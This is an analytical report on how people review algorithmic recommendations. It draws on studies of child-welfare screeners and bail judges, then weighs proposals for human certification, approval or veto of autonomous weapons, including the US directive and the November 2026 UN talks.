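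### Fear, a deadline and machine advice together

No published experiment appears to have combined realistic fear, a deadline and machine recommendations. In the Dutch police experiments, officers faced the threat of being hit by pellets but received no recommendations. In the Belgian experiment, military participants received recommendations and had four seconds to decide, but they faced no threat.

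Adding the separate results together would not reliably predict how frightened people respond to a machine's recommendations. They might follow the machine more because they have less attention for checking it. They might instead stare at the apparent threat and ignore the screen. Or they might accept recommendations to attack and reject those to hold fire, which would make the machine's correct advice least effective when it could save an innocent person.

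Researchers could test these possibilities by adding a machine's label of "armed" or "unarmed" to the Dutch experiment before each suspect appeared. The labels would be wrong in a known share of trials, and researchers would vary whether the pellet cannon was on and how much time officers had. False dispatch reports already make calm officers shoot more unarmed people in simulators, so a false label would probably have some effect even with the cannon off. The experiment would mainly test whether fear makes that effect larger, and whether a correct "unarmed" label still helps officers hold fire when they know labels may be wrong.

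## Civilian reviewers with more time: child-welfare screeners and bail judges

For years, child-welfare agencies and courts have used algorithms to advise their staff, so researchers can study reviewers who make real decisions. These reviewers face little physical danger and usually have minutes to decide. They may also have information the algorithm lacks, such as what a caller has just said about a child. If they still review badly, fear and haste cannot fully explain bad review.

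A soldier deciding whether to fire mostly has to identify what is there now, while a bail judge has to predict what someone will do over the coming months. Civilian reviewers' mistakes are usually easier to reverse, but feedback is slower and less complete. An officer who shoots a man holding a phone usually discovers the mistake within seconds. A judge may wait months to hear that police have rearrested someone the court released, and can never learn whether a person kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble.

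The kind of task may also affect how people treat a machine's advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that most research on automation bias concerns identification tasks, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit. Research on the opposite problem, people ignoring good algorithms, mostly concerns predictions about behaviour.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

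When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 an algorithm has given the screener a risk score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the chance that safety problems will be serious enough for a judge to remove the child from home within two years. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software flagged the case for investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

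The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like one with little or none. Most scores were still close to what they should have been. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

| What the screener saw | What the tool should have shown | Share sent for investigation |
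|---|---|---|
| Flag | All flagged cases, right or wrong | 66% |
| Flag | No flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

Screeners dismissed about a third of the flagged cases, even though this meant asking a supervisor. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a case with a middling score if that score should have been higher. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county offered services to more than half of the families whose middling scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

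Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account and a database with hundreds of items on the family, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal records. When the tool treated a family's history as zero, the screener could still look up the correct history. The analysts at Minab lacked this advantage as long as they relied on the old targeting database.

### What the faulty scores can show

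A screener who never looked at the score could have produced much the same pattern. The cases with scores that were too low really were riskier, so anyone who listened to the call and read the file would have investigated more of them. Showing that screeners corrected the scores therefore also requires evidence that they paid attention to them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a second paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), provides that evidence. After the county introduced the tool, screeners sent 77% of the cases that deserved a flag for investigation, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. They had therefore changed their decisions in line with the tool without following it blindly.

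The follow-up also weakens the result for wrong flags. It found only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. Screeners seemed to investigate these cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. This hints at automation bias, but the sample was too small to establish it. The evidence that screeners noticed scores that were too low is much stronger than the evidence that they resisted wrong flags.

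For a weapon, the weaker result matters more, because a wrong flag resembles a mistaken recommendation to attack. The fault also depended partly on the family's circumstances, which may have made some errors easier to notice. The county's decision to offer services is an imperfect test of who needed an investigation, because the social workers who visited the families may have relied on some of the same records.

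### Judging bail decisions when the outcome is missing

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

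The narrow legal aim was to release most people while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests, together called misconduct. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

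Judges had jailed some of those low-scoring people, and nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done after release. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group.

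The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The result hardly changed when they counted only new arrests, weighted offences by their social cost, or extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The overall figures show how this could happen. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, but the estimate for releasing everyone is only 14.7%. If x is the rate that the jailed defendants would have had:

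0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × x = 14.7%

This gives an x of about 9%, which would mean that judges tended to jail the safer defendants. But the calculation is fragile, since raising the 14.7% by its standard error of one point raises x to about 15%, close to the rate among the people released. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

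### What the better judges did differently

Years of experience, a law degree, political party and the number of overrides did not predict which judges did well. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that police work may encourage fast decisions without enough thought about alternatives, the habit the Chicago police course tried to change.

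To find out whether the better judges had better information or just used the algorithm's information better, the researchers modeled each group's release decisions using only facts that the algorithm also used. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from something outside the algorithm's data, which the researchers call private information.

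Both groups of judges had access to much of the same private information. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the weaker ones placed more importance on race, while the better ones placed more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The judges were in no danger, but a frightening case seems to have led the weaker ones to jail people on less evidence.

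Drug or alcohol treatment and supervision may also explain the better judges' results, since these judges ordered them more often. If these measures prevent some misconduct, a judge who orders them will seem better at predicting who is safe to release when the judge has made the same people safer. The study cannot rule this out because it assumes that a defendant's conduct does not depend on which judge grants the release. An officer who approves or blocks a strike has no equivalent way to improve the outcome.

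### A randomised trial with one judge

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial they ran with the statistician Kosuke Imai in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. In a random half of the 1,891 cases, the judge also saw an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers recorded whether the person missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime.

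Random assignment helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 who behave well in the first half and 620 in the second. Nobody knows how many people in each half would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both. Whatever that number is, the judge must have imposed about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails in the second half.

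The judge agreed with the algorithm in about 76% of cases with the advice and 70% without it, but the advice did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three outcomes. Following the algorithm alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white people.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the study of 62 judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas in Dane County the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge without advice imposed it in 25%. The algorithm may therefore have had a worse criterion than the judge without having lower sensitivity. The Dane County judge could also have been one of the better judges.

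A trial with one judge cannot show how much judges vary. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the cases in the full trial, and the judge may have applied lessons from the advice to cases without it. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, so cash bail does not always mean jail.

### How recommendations change a judge's incentives

The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a larger effect in marginal cases in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released person commits a crime. That protection may lead a judge to follow the advice without finding it any more convincing, and an analyst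 in a targeting unit that punishes missed targets might do the same.

Public scrutiny can make judges more likely to follow an algorithm without making them noticeably more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct barely changed.

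### Better results in child protection

A trial in Colorado gives the most encouraging recent evidence. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether child-protection teams could see a risk score for 4,681 children. Teams of about five people discussed each report for a matter of minutes. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of harm from hospital records was also lower for these children, and that difference just met the threshold.

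The teams did not choose which children to investigate by score alone. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, so the teams always had important information that the algorithm lacked. Their notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison depends on statistical modelling because the algorithm never ran the hotline by itself, but the trial directly measured the benefit of giving people the score.

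Another randomised evaluation, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score provided foster care or services to more of the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could have come from removing children from the homes people had been reporting. Both trials support giving reviewers a risk score, but neither directly tested whether a reviewer improves an algorithm's decisions.

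### Race and overrides

After Allegheny County introduced the tool, screeners investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. If the tool alone had selected the same total number of cases, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Human review therefore reduced the racial gap from 15 points to 9, the same gap as before the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how closely screeners followed the score. The gap shrank because screeners followed the score less strictly than a machine would have. They were still more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score.

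Overrides can also widen racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. In the study of 62 judges, about a third produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and these judges tended to be more accurate. After the upsetting cases, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-White defendants and hardly at all for White ones.

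In Colorado, when the team could not see the score, low-scoring Black children were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. When the team could see it, the rates were similar. The size of this change is very uncertain because only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

### Time, information, skill, feedback and selection

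None of these studies varied how long reviewers had. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the Allegheny screeners were helped by time to inspect the records and by earlier experience of working without a score. That is plausible, but all the screeners had the records, so the study did not test whether time to inspect them helped. The Colorado teams improved even though the score did not significantly change the length of their discussions. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Laboratory experiments that set different deadlines are better evidence about the effect of time.

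The bail study comes closest to isolating private information, but it counts everything the algorithm's data could not explain as private information, including mood, inconsistency and the effects of treatment orders. A direct test would give some reviewers an extra file and withhold it from others.

The effect of feedback is even harder to assess. More experienced judges did no better, perhaps because judges rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, or perhaps because good judgment in these cases is hard to learn. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the people they released who later committed misconduct. Such reports would leave out people whom judges jailed unnecessarily, so they could make judges harsher without making them more accurate.

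Selection can mean that some reviewers receive easier cases or that an organisation has chosen better reviewers. The court's near-random rota largely removes the first problem in the bail study, but the Allegheny comparison has no similar safeguard. The bail study cannot show whether police work made judges worse or whether the court had recruited less suitable people from the police.

The best-supported cause is a lasting difference between reviewers. Judges who beat the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to beat it in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. An organisation could therefore try to choose reviewers by their records, but it would need a great many cases for each reviewer. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was still too few to measure any one judge's performance reliably.

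## Proposals for where to place the human decision

Child-welfare screeners and bail judges must decide each case individually. A military has more choice about when people make decisions. People can set a weapon's rules and test it before switching it on, approve each attack, or watch the weapon operate and stop it if it goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Time | Information | Errors the person can still correct |
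|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and testing before activation | Engineers, testers and the commander who activates the weapon | Hours to years | Test results and forecasts about the target area | Faults in the weapon or its rules that appear in tests or planning |
| Approval of each attack (in the loop) | An operator or commander | Seconds to hours | The current view of the target and the machine's recommendation | A mistaken recommendation that the person recognises |
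| Veto during operation (on the loop) | An operator watching one or more weapons | Often seconds or less | Much the same, but with attention split between weapons | A mistaken attack that the person notices in time |

A military can combine these arrangements. The dispute is mainly about which of them should do the most to prevent mistaken attacks.

### Arkin's argument that machines need not act from fear

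The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Engineers can build a robot without fear or anger, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold fire until the evidence is strong. Arkin also thought robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the error that specialists suspected aboard the *Vincennes*.

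Self-protection matters because it lowers the earlier threshold for shooting, A/(A + M). Suppose the harm of killing a harmless person (A) is rated 10. If a miss (M) would lead to a soldier's death, also rated 10, the threshold is 50%. If a miss would lead only to the loss of a robot, rated 1, the threshold rises to about 91%.

Much of this advantage comes from keeping the soldier out of danger, so a robot that a person controls remotely would have it too. The advantage shrinks when the weapon protects people, as missile defences do. A machine without fear can also have a low threshold for identifying threats if its designers gave it one. In 2003, the Patriot system's broad criteria led its computer to classify a descending jet as a missile.

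Arkin would store the laws of war in a robot's permanent memory and, as Heller notes, require "two-key" permission to override them. This could stop a commander from ordering a massacre, but it would not protect civilians whom the robot had mistaken for fighters, because the rule against attacking civilians covers only people the robot has classified as civilians.

### Heller's case for human certification

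Heller makes the fullest argument for moving the human decision earlier. He argues that because of bias, exhaustion, fear and anger, few soldiers in combat see accurately, reason well and control their emotions. Critics of autonomous weapons implicitly have such soldiers in mind, which he considers the wrong standard for judging a machine. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do.

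The experiments with police officers partly support him on fear. For bias, he cites a 1993 experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, in which trained naval officers judged how threatening aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. The officers had evidence including radar emissions, airline schedules and replies to radio warnings. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source was, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusion. The order in which evidence arrived had a particularly strong effect. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. This was a simulation, so people can evidently make such errors without being in danger.

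Heller then argues that people who control a weapon during combat have the same weaknesses as soldiers, plus three that come from working with a machine. They may trust it too much or too little. They also have to watch it constantly, which is exhausting, or switch suddenly from idleness to intense concentration, which leads to mistakes. He cites research in which expertise, teamwork and warnings all failed to prevent overtrust. He expects these problems to grow as weapons become more reliable, faster and able to attack in swarms.

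Heller proposes "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. People would choose a lawful target, group of targets or general class of target, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They would do both before the attack, when they are more likely to be rested, can consult others and have time for deliberate reasoning. Heller accepts that certifiers will still be biased, but expects them to be less biased than people deciding during combat.

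His criticism of human decisions in combat is stronger than his case for certification. He infers from certifiers' working conditions that they will make fewer errors, but he cites no measured error rates for them. People who were not in combat chose Patriot's broad criteria and left the Minab school on a target list for years. An early mistake can also spread further than a soldier's misreading of one target, because a bad rule can produce the same error in every weapon that uses it.

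The requirement that the weapon match human soldiers is also hard to apply, because no published record shows how often soldiers attack the wrong target. A tester could compare the weapon with soldiers in a simulator, but those soldiers would be less frightened than soldiers in combat, and fear in combat is a large part of Heller's argument.

Militaries often choose where an operator sits, what the screen shows and how many weapons the operator supervises. Heller therefore too quickly dismisses the remedy of changing the circumstances in which people make decisions. He says this is the only promising way to reduce the effect of emotion, but that militaries do not choose those circumstances in combat.

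### Situations that certifiers cannot foresee

Just Security gives an example of how a careful decision can go out of date. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. US policy is unclear on whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. Even a calm commander may not have considered this question at launch.

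Surrender is a harder case because it depends so much on context, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that robots could judge it reliably. But *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, points out that he accepts this does not rule out robots in roles where surrender rarely arises. Certification therefore suits narrow targets best. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s. A radar can still stand next to a school, so the certifier must also limit where the weapon may go.

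Rare errors are hard to find in tests. At Patriot's 2003 rate of about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 flights, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 95% chance of showing no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew during the war. Simulated flights are cheaper, but they include only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

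A rough calculation shows how unforeseen situations affect the choice between certification and approval. Suppose 2% of a weapon's attacks are mistaken in tested conditions and 30% in untested ones. If 50 of its 1,000 attacks occur in untested conditions, about 34 of the 1,000 will be mistaken. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions would correct about 20 mistakes and overturn about 48 correct decisions. If the same person reviewed only the 50 attacks in untested conditions, they would correct nine mistakes and overturn about two correct decisions.

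This makes selective review look attractive, but the weapon would have to detect unfamiliar conditions, and a computer can assign high confidence to a case unlike anything in its tests. The calculation also treats a missed target and a mistaken attack as equally bad. If mistaken attacks were five times as bad, reviewing all 1,000 cases would be worthwhile too.

### Approval at the time of attack

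Only someone who sees the target shortly before the attack can notice that a child has entered the courtyard or that a soldier has dropped his rifle. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, set out three conditions for meaningful human control in 2014. Heller notes that most later proposals follow them:

- The person has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and can react to changes.
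- The person has "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target", including whether the attack is necessary and proportionate.
- The person can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

These conditions roughly match the three factors (i, n and r) in the earlier formula for how many errors a reviewer catches. The factors are multiplied, so a reviewer catches no errors if any one of them is zero, and ICRAC is therefore right to require all three conditions.

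The conditions are hard to enforce because they contain no numbers. Nobody in a war has full awareness of a target area, so a strict reading would prohibit a lot of ordinary artillery fire. A loose reading would let a commander call 20 seconds "sufficient". Heller objects that the conditions require an unrealistically rational person. This objection is persuasive for a decision made in seconds under attack, but less so for a planned strike on a building, where the person approving it may have hours and face no danger.

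Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found ICRAC, distinguishes five levels of control in *Staying in the Loop* (2016):

1. A person studies the target before starting any attack.
2. The machine lists possible targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. The machine selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The machine selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
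5. The machine selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey rejects levels 4 and 5 and warns that level 3 encourages automation bias. His levels are more useful than the distinction between in the loop and on the loop, because the human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3 but has to think much more at some of these levels than at others. The reported use of Lavender in Gaza resembles level 3. At level 1, the person has to form their own view of the target. This may help, although many participants in the robot experiment abandoned the view they had first formed.

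In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, as well as human supervisors able to intervene in time. The position combines advance rules with a veto, without requiring human approval of every attack. The ban on targeting people avoids some of the hardest judgments, such as whether someone is surrendering, but people inside a vehicle or building would still depend on the other limits for protection.

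### A veto during operation

A veto takes the least time but gives the person the least opportunity to think. Heller quotes a Human Rights Watch passage describing operators who have only half a second to override a machine. The Tempe police officers needed slightly longer than that just to respond to a pattern of lights. An operator can act on an existing doubt in half a second but can hardly investigate a new one.

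The number of weapons each operator supervises also matters. Suppose one operator watches 20 drones, each of which selects a target every ten minutes, for a total of 120 targets an hour. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the operator can check only 80 of them. If the drones can attack without approval, the other 40 attacks go ahead unexamined. If each attack needs approval, those 40 wait, and some targets might escape.

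Heller concludes that controlling a swarm will be "cognitively impossible". That is probably true if one person has to judge every target separately, but that person might still notice that the whole swarm had entered the wrong area and call it back. A veto is better suited to errors that develop slowly and are easy to see than to a single misidentified vehicle.

### Moral objections that do not depend on error rates

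Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a person should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. The Red Cross argues that these weapons remove the possibility that a person will decide not to use force even though it would be lawful.

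Heller answers that an autonomous weapon carries out rules people have chosen and decides nothing itself, so a human has decided to kill. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody made a decision, but it does not answer Heyns, who wants someone to consider each killing. Someone who certifies a weapon approves a class of targets without knowing who will be in it. However, Heyns's requirement would also condemn landmines. Human approval of each target may not meet it either, since a person who approves a name after a glance has hardly made a new decision.

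Heller counters the argument from restraint with an estimate by Gregory McNeal that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, which compassion cannot prevent. He also discusses British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's comrades would now learn where the British trenches were. The story shows that mercy can endanger the soldiers who show it, but not that mercy is wrong. The 70% estimate also leaves many deaths that had other causes.

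The disagreement is partly about what people would give up for a human decision. Suppose a certified weapon would kill 20 civilians in a campaign, while the same weapon with human approval would kill 30. Someone who agrees with Heyns has to accept the ten additional deaths or say at what number they would change their mind. Better measurements of human error could change these figures, but they could not settle whether a human decision is worth the additional deaths.

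Heller finds a different objection most persuasive, that autonomous weapons reduce casualties and so make it easier for democratic states to go to war. Moving the human decision would not remove that concern, because a remote-controlled weapon that needs approval for each attack also keeps the soldiers of the side using it out of danger.

### The US rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment"

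The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew under missile attack needs different rules from an analyst choosing a building to target. But the phrase does not specify who must exercise judgment or when.

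Most of the directive's detailed requirements apply before activation. Deveraux describes requirements for approval by several senior officials, realistic testing and safeguards against hacking. The military services must also train operators to understand what a system can and cannot do. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it has to get new instructions from a person, return to base or destroy itself.

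The rule is therefore closer to Heller's certification than to ICRAC's control, although it allows a commander to require approval of every attack. Deveraux criticises it for covering how to develop autonomous weapons but including little on how to use them, and counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate".

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the 2026 White House memorandum that ordered an update to the directive, also requires yearly reviews afterward. The update must take account of advances in AI and respect the chain of command. The order for the update does not mention a minimum review time, a limit on workload or a test for reviewers. Just Security wrote in late July that the 90-day period for the update was still running, so the deadline fell in October at the latest.

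### The Army War College proposal and advance instructions

Deveraux published his proposal in January 2026, before the White House order. It is his own view, not Army policy. He argues that "a human is always in the loop" because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when to use it. He wants the Pentagon to define the loop this way and regulate four things:

- **Certification.** Operators would study the weapons and pass through evaluated, simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do.
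- **Authority.** Planning by a certified staff would count as appropriate human judgment. Senior headquarters would release the most controversial weapons, and brigades or battalions could release others.
- **Restrictions.** The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look civilian. Each unit would also complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
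- **Accountability.** Commanders would report and investigate unintended attacks, and a database like the one for aviation accidents would spread the lessons.

The plan improves on Heller's by testing the people as well as the machine. The reports of unintended attacks would also help correct bad rules before they caused more harm. But the proposed definition of the loop is too broad. If designing and launching a weapon always puts a human in the loop, the phrase "human in the loop" no longer distinguishes a weapon that waits for approval from one that does not. A government could then truthfully promise to keep humans in the loop without promising them any role at the moment of attack.

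Like Deveraux's checklist, the proposal in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by the philosopher Kate Devitt, relies on instructions given in advance. A commander would record what an autonomous weapon may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Devitt compares this to patients recording what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since a patient's instructions may not cover the illness that occurs.

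Good advance instructions therefore have to include what the weapon should do when the situation doesn't match them. For the scattered tanks, the commander could tell the drones to return unless at least half the formation is still together. That would allow some tanks to escape, and an enemy who learned the rule could scatter on purpose. But it would be safer for other people in the area than letting the drones search for similar vehicles.

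### The UN talks in November 2026

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

Since 2023 an expert group had been working on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported its draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group then adopted a weaker final report than many had wanted, but Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*,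 2026).

The November review conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed that states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, and states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

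Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This goes slightly further than the earlier mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also blames both countries, but the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russian.

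Defining human control is still a separate obstacle. Deveraux reports that in 2024 Russia called it inappropriate even to introduce "meaningful human control" into the discussion, because it considered the term political and not legal. States that agree to "elaborate" an instrument could therefore still disagree about whether a person must approve each attack.

### Minimum times, workload limits and tests

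An inspector could check compliance with a minimum review time, a limit on how many targets each reviewer handles or a test that reviewers must pass, but the main rules and proposals include few such requirements.

| Text | Minimum review time | Workload limit per reviewer | Performance test for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's conditions | "Sufficient", with no figure | None | None |
| Red Cross position | "Timely" intervention, with no figure | None | None |
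| Directive 3000.09 | Apparently none | Apparently none | Training, apparently with no pass mark |
| Deveraux | None | None | Evaluated simulated missions, with no stated pass mark |
| UN decision of November 2026 | None | None | None |

Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested a minimum time of five seconds, with exceptions for urgent defence. No other proposal discussed so far sets a minimum. A single figure would be too long for some missile defences and far too short for checking a building. Minimums that vary by type of target would be more sensible, with a workload limit to stop commanders giving one person several targets at once.

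Deveraux's simulated missions come closest to a performance test, but they would certify the people who plan and launch attacks, not those who review recommendations. A test for reviewers would have to mix correct and mistaken recommendations and count how many of each the reviewer rejected. It would also have to match the deadlines and workload of the real job, since someone who passes with 10 minutes per target may fail with 20 seconds.
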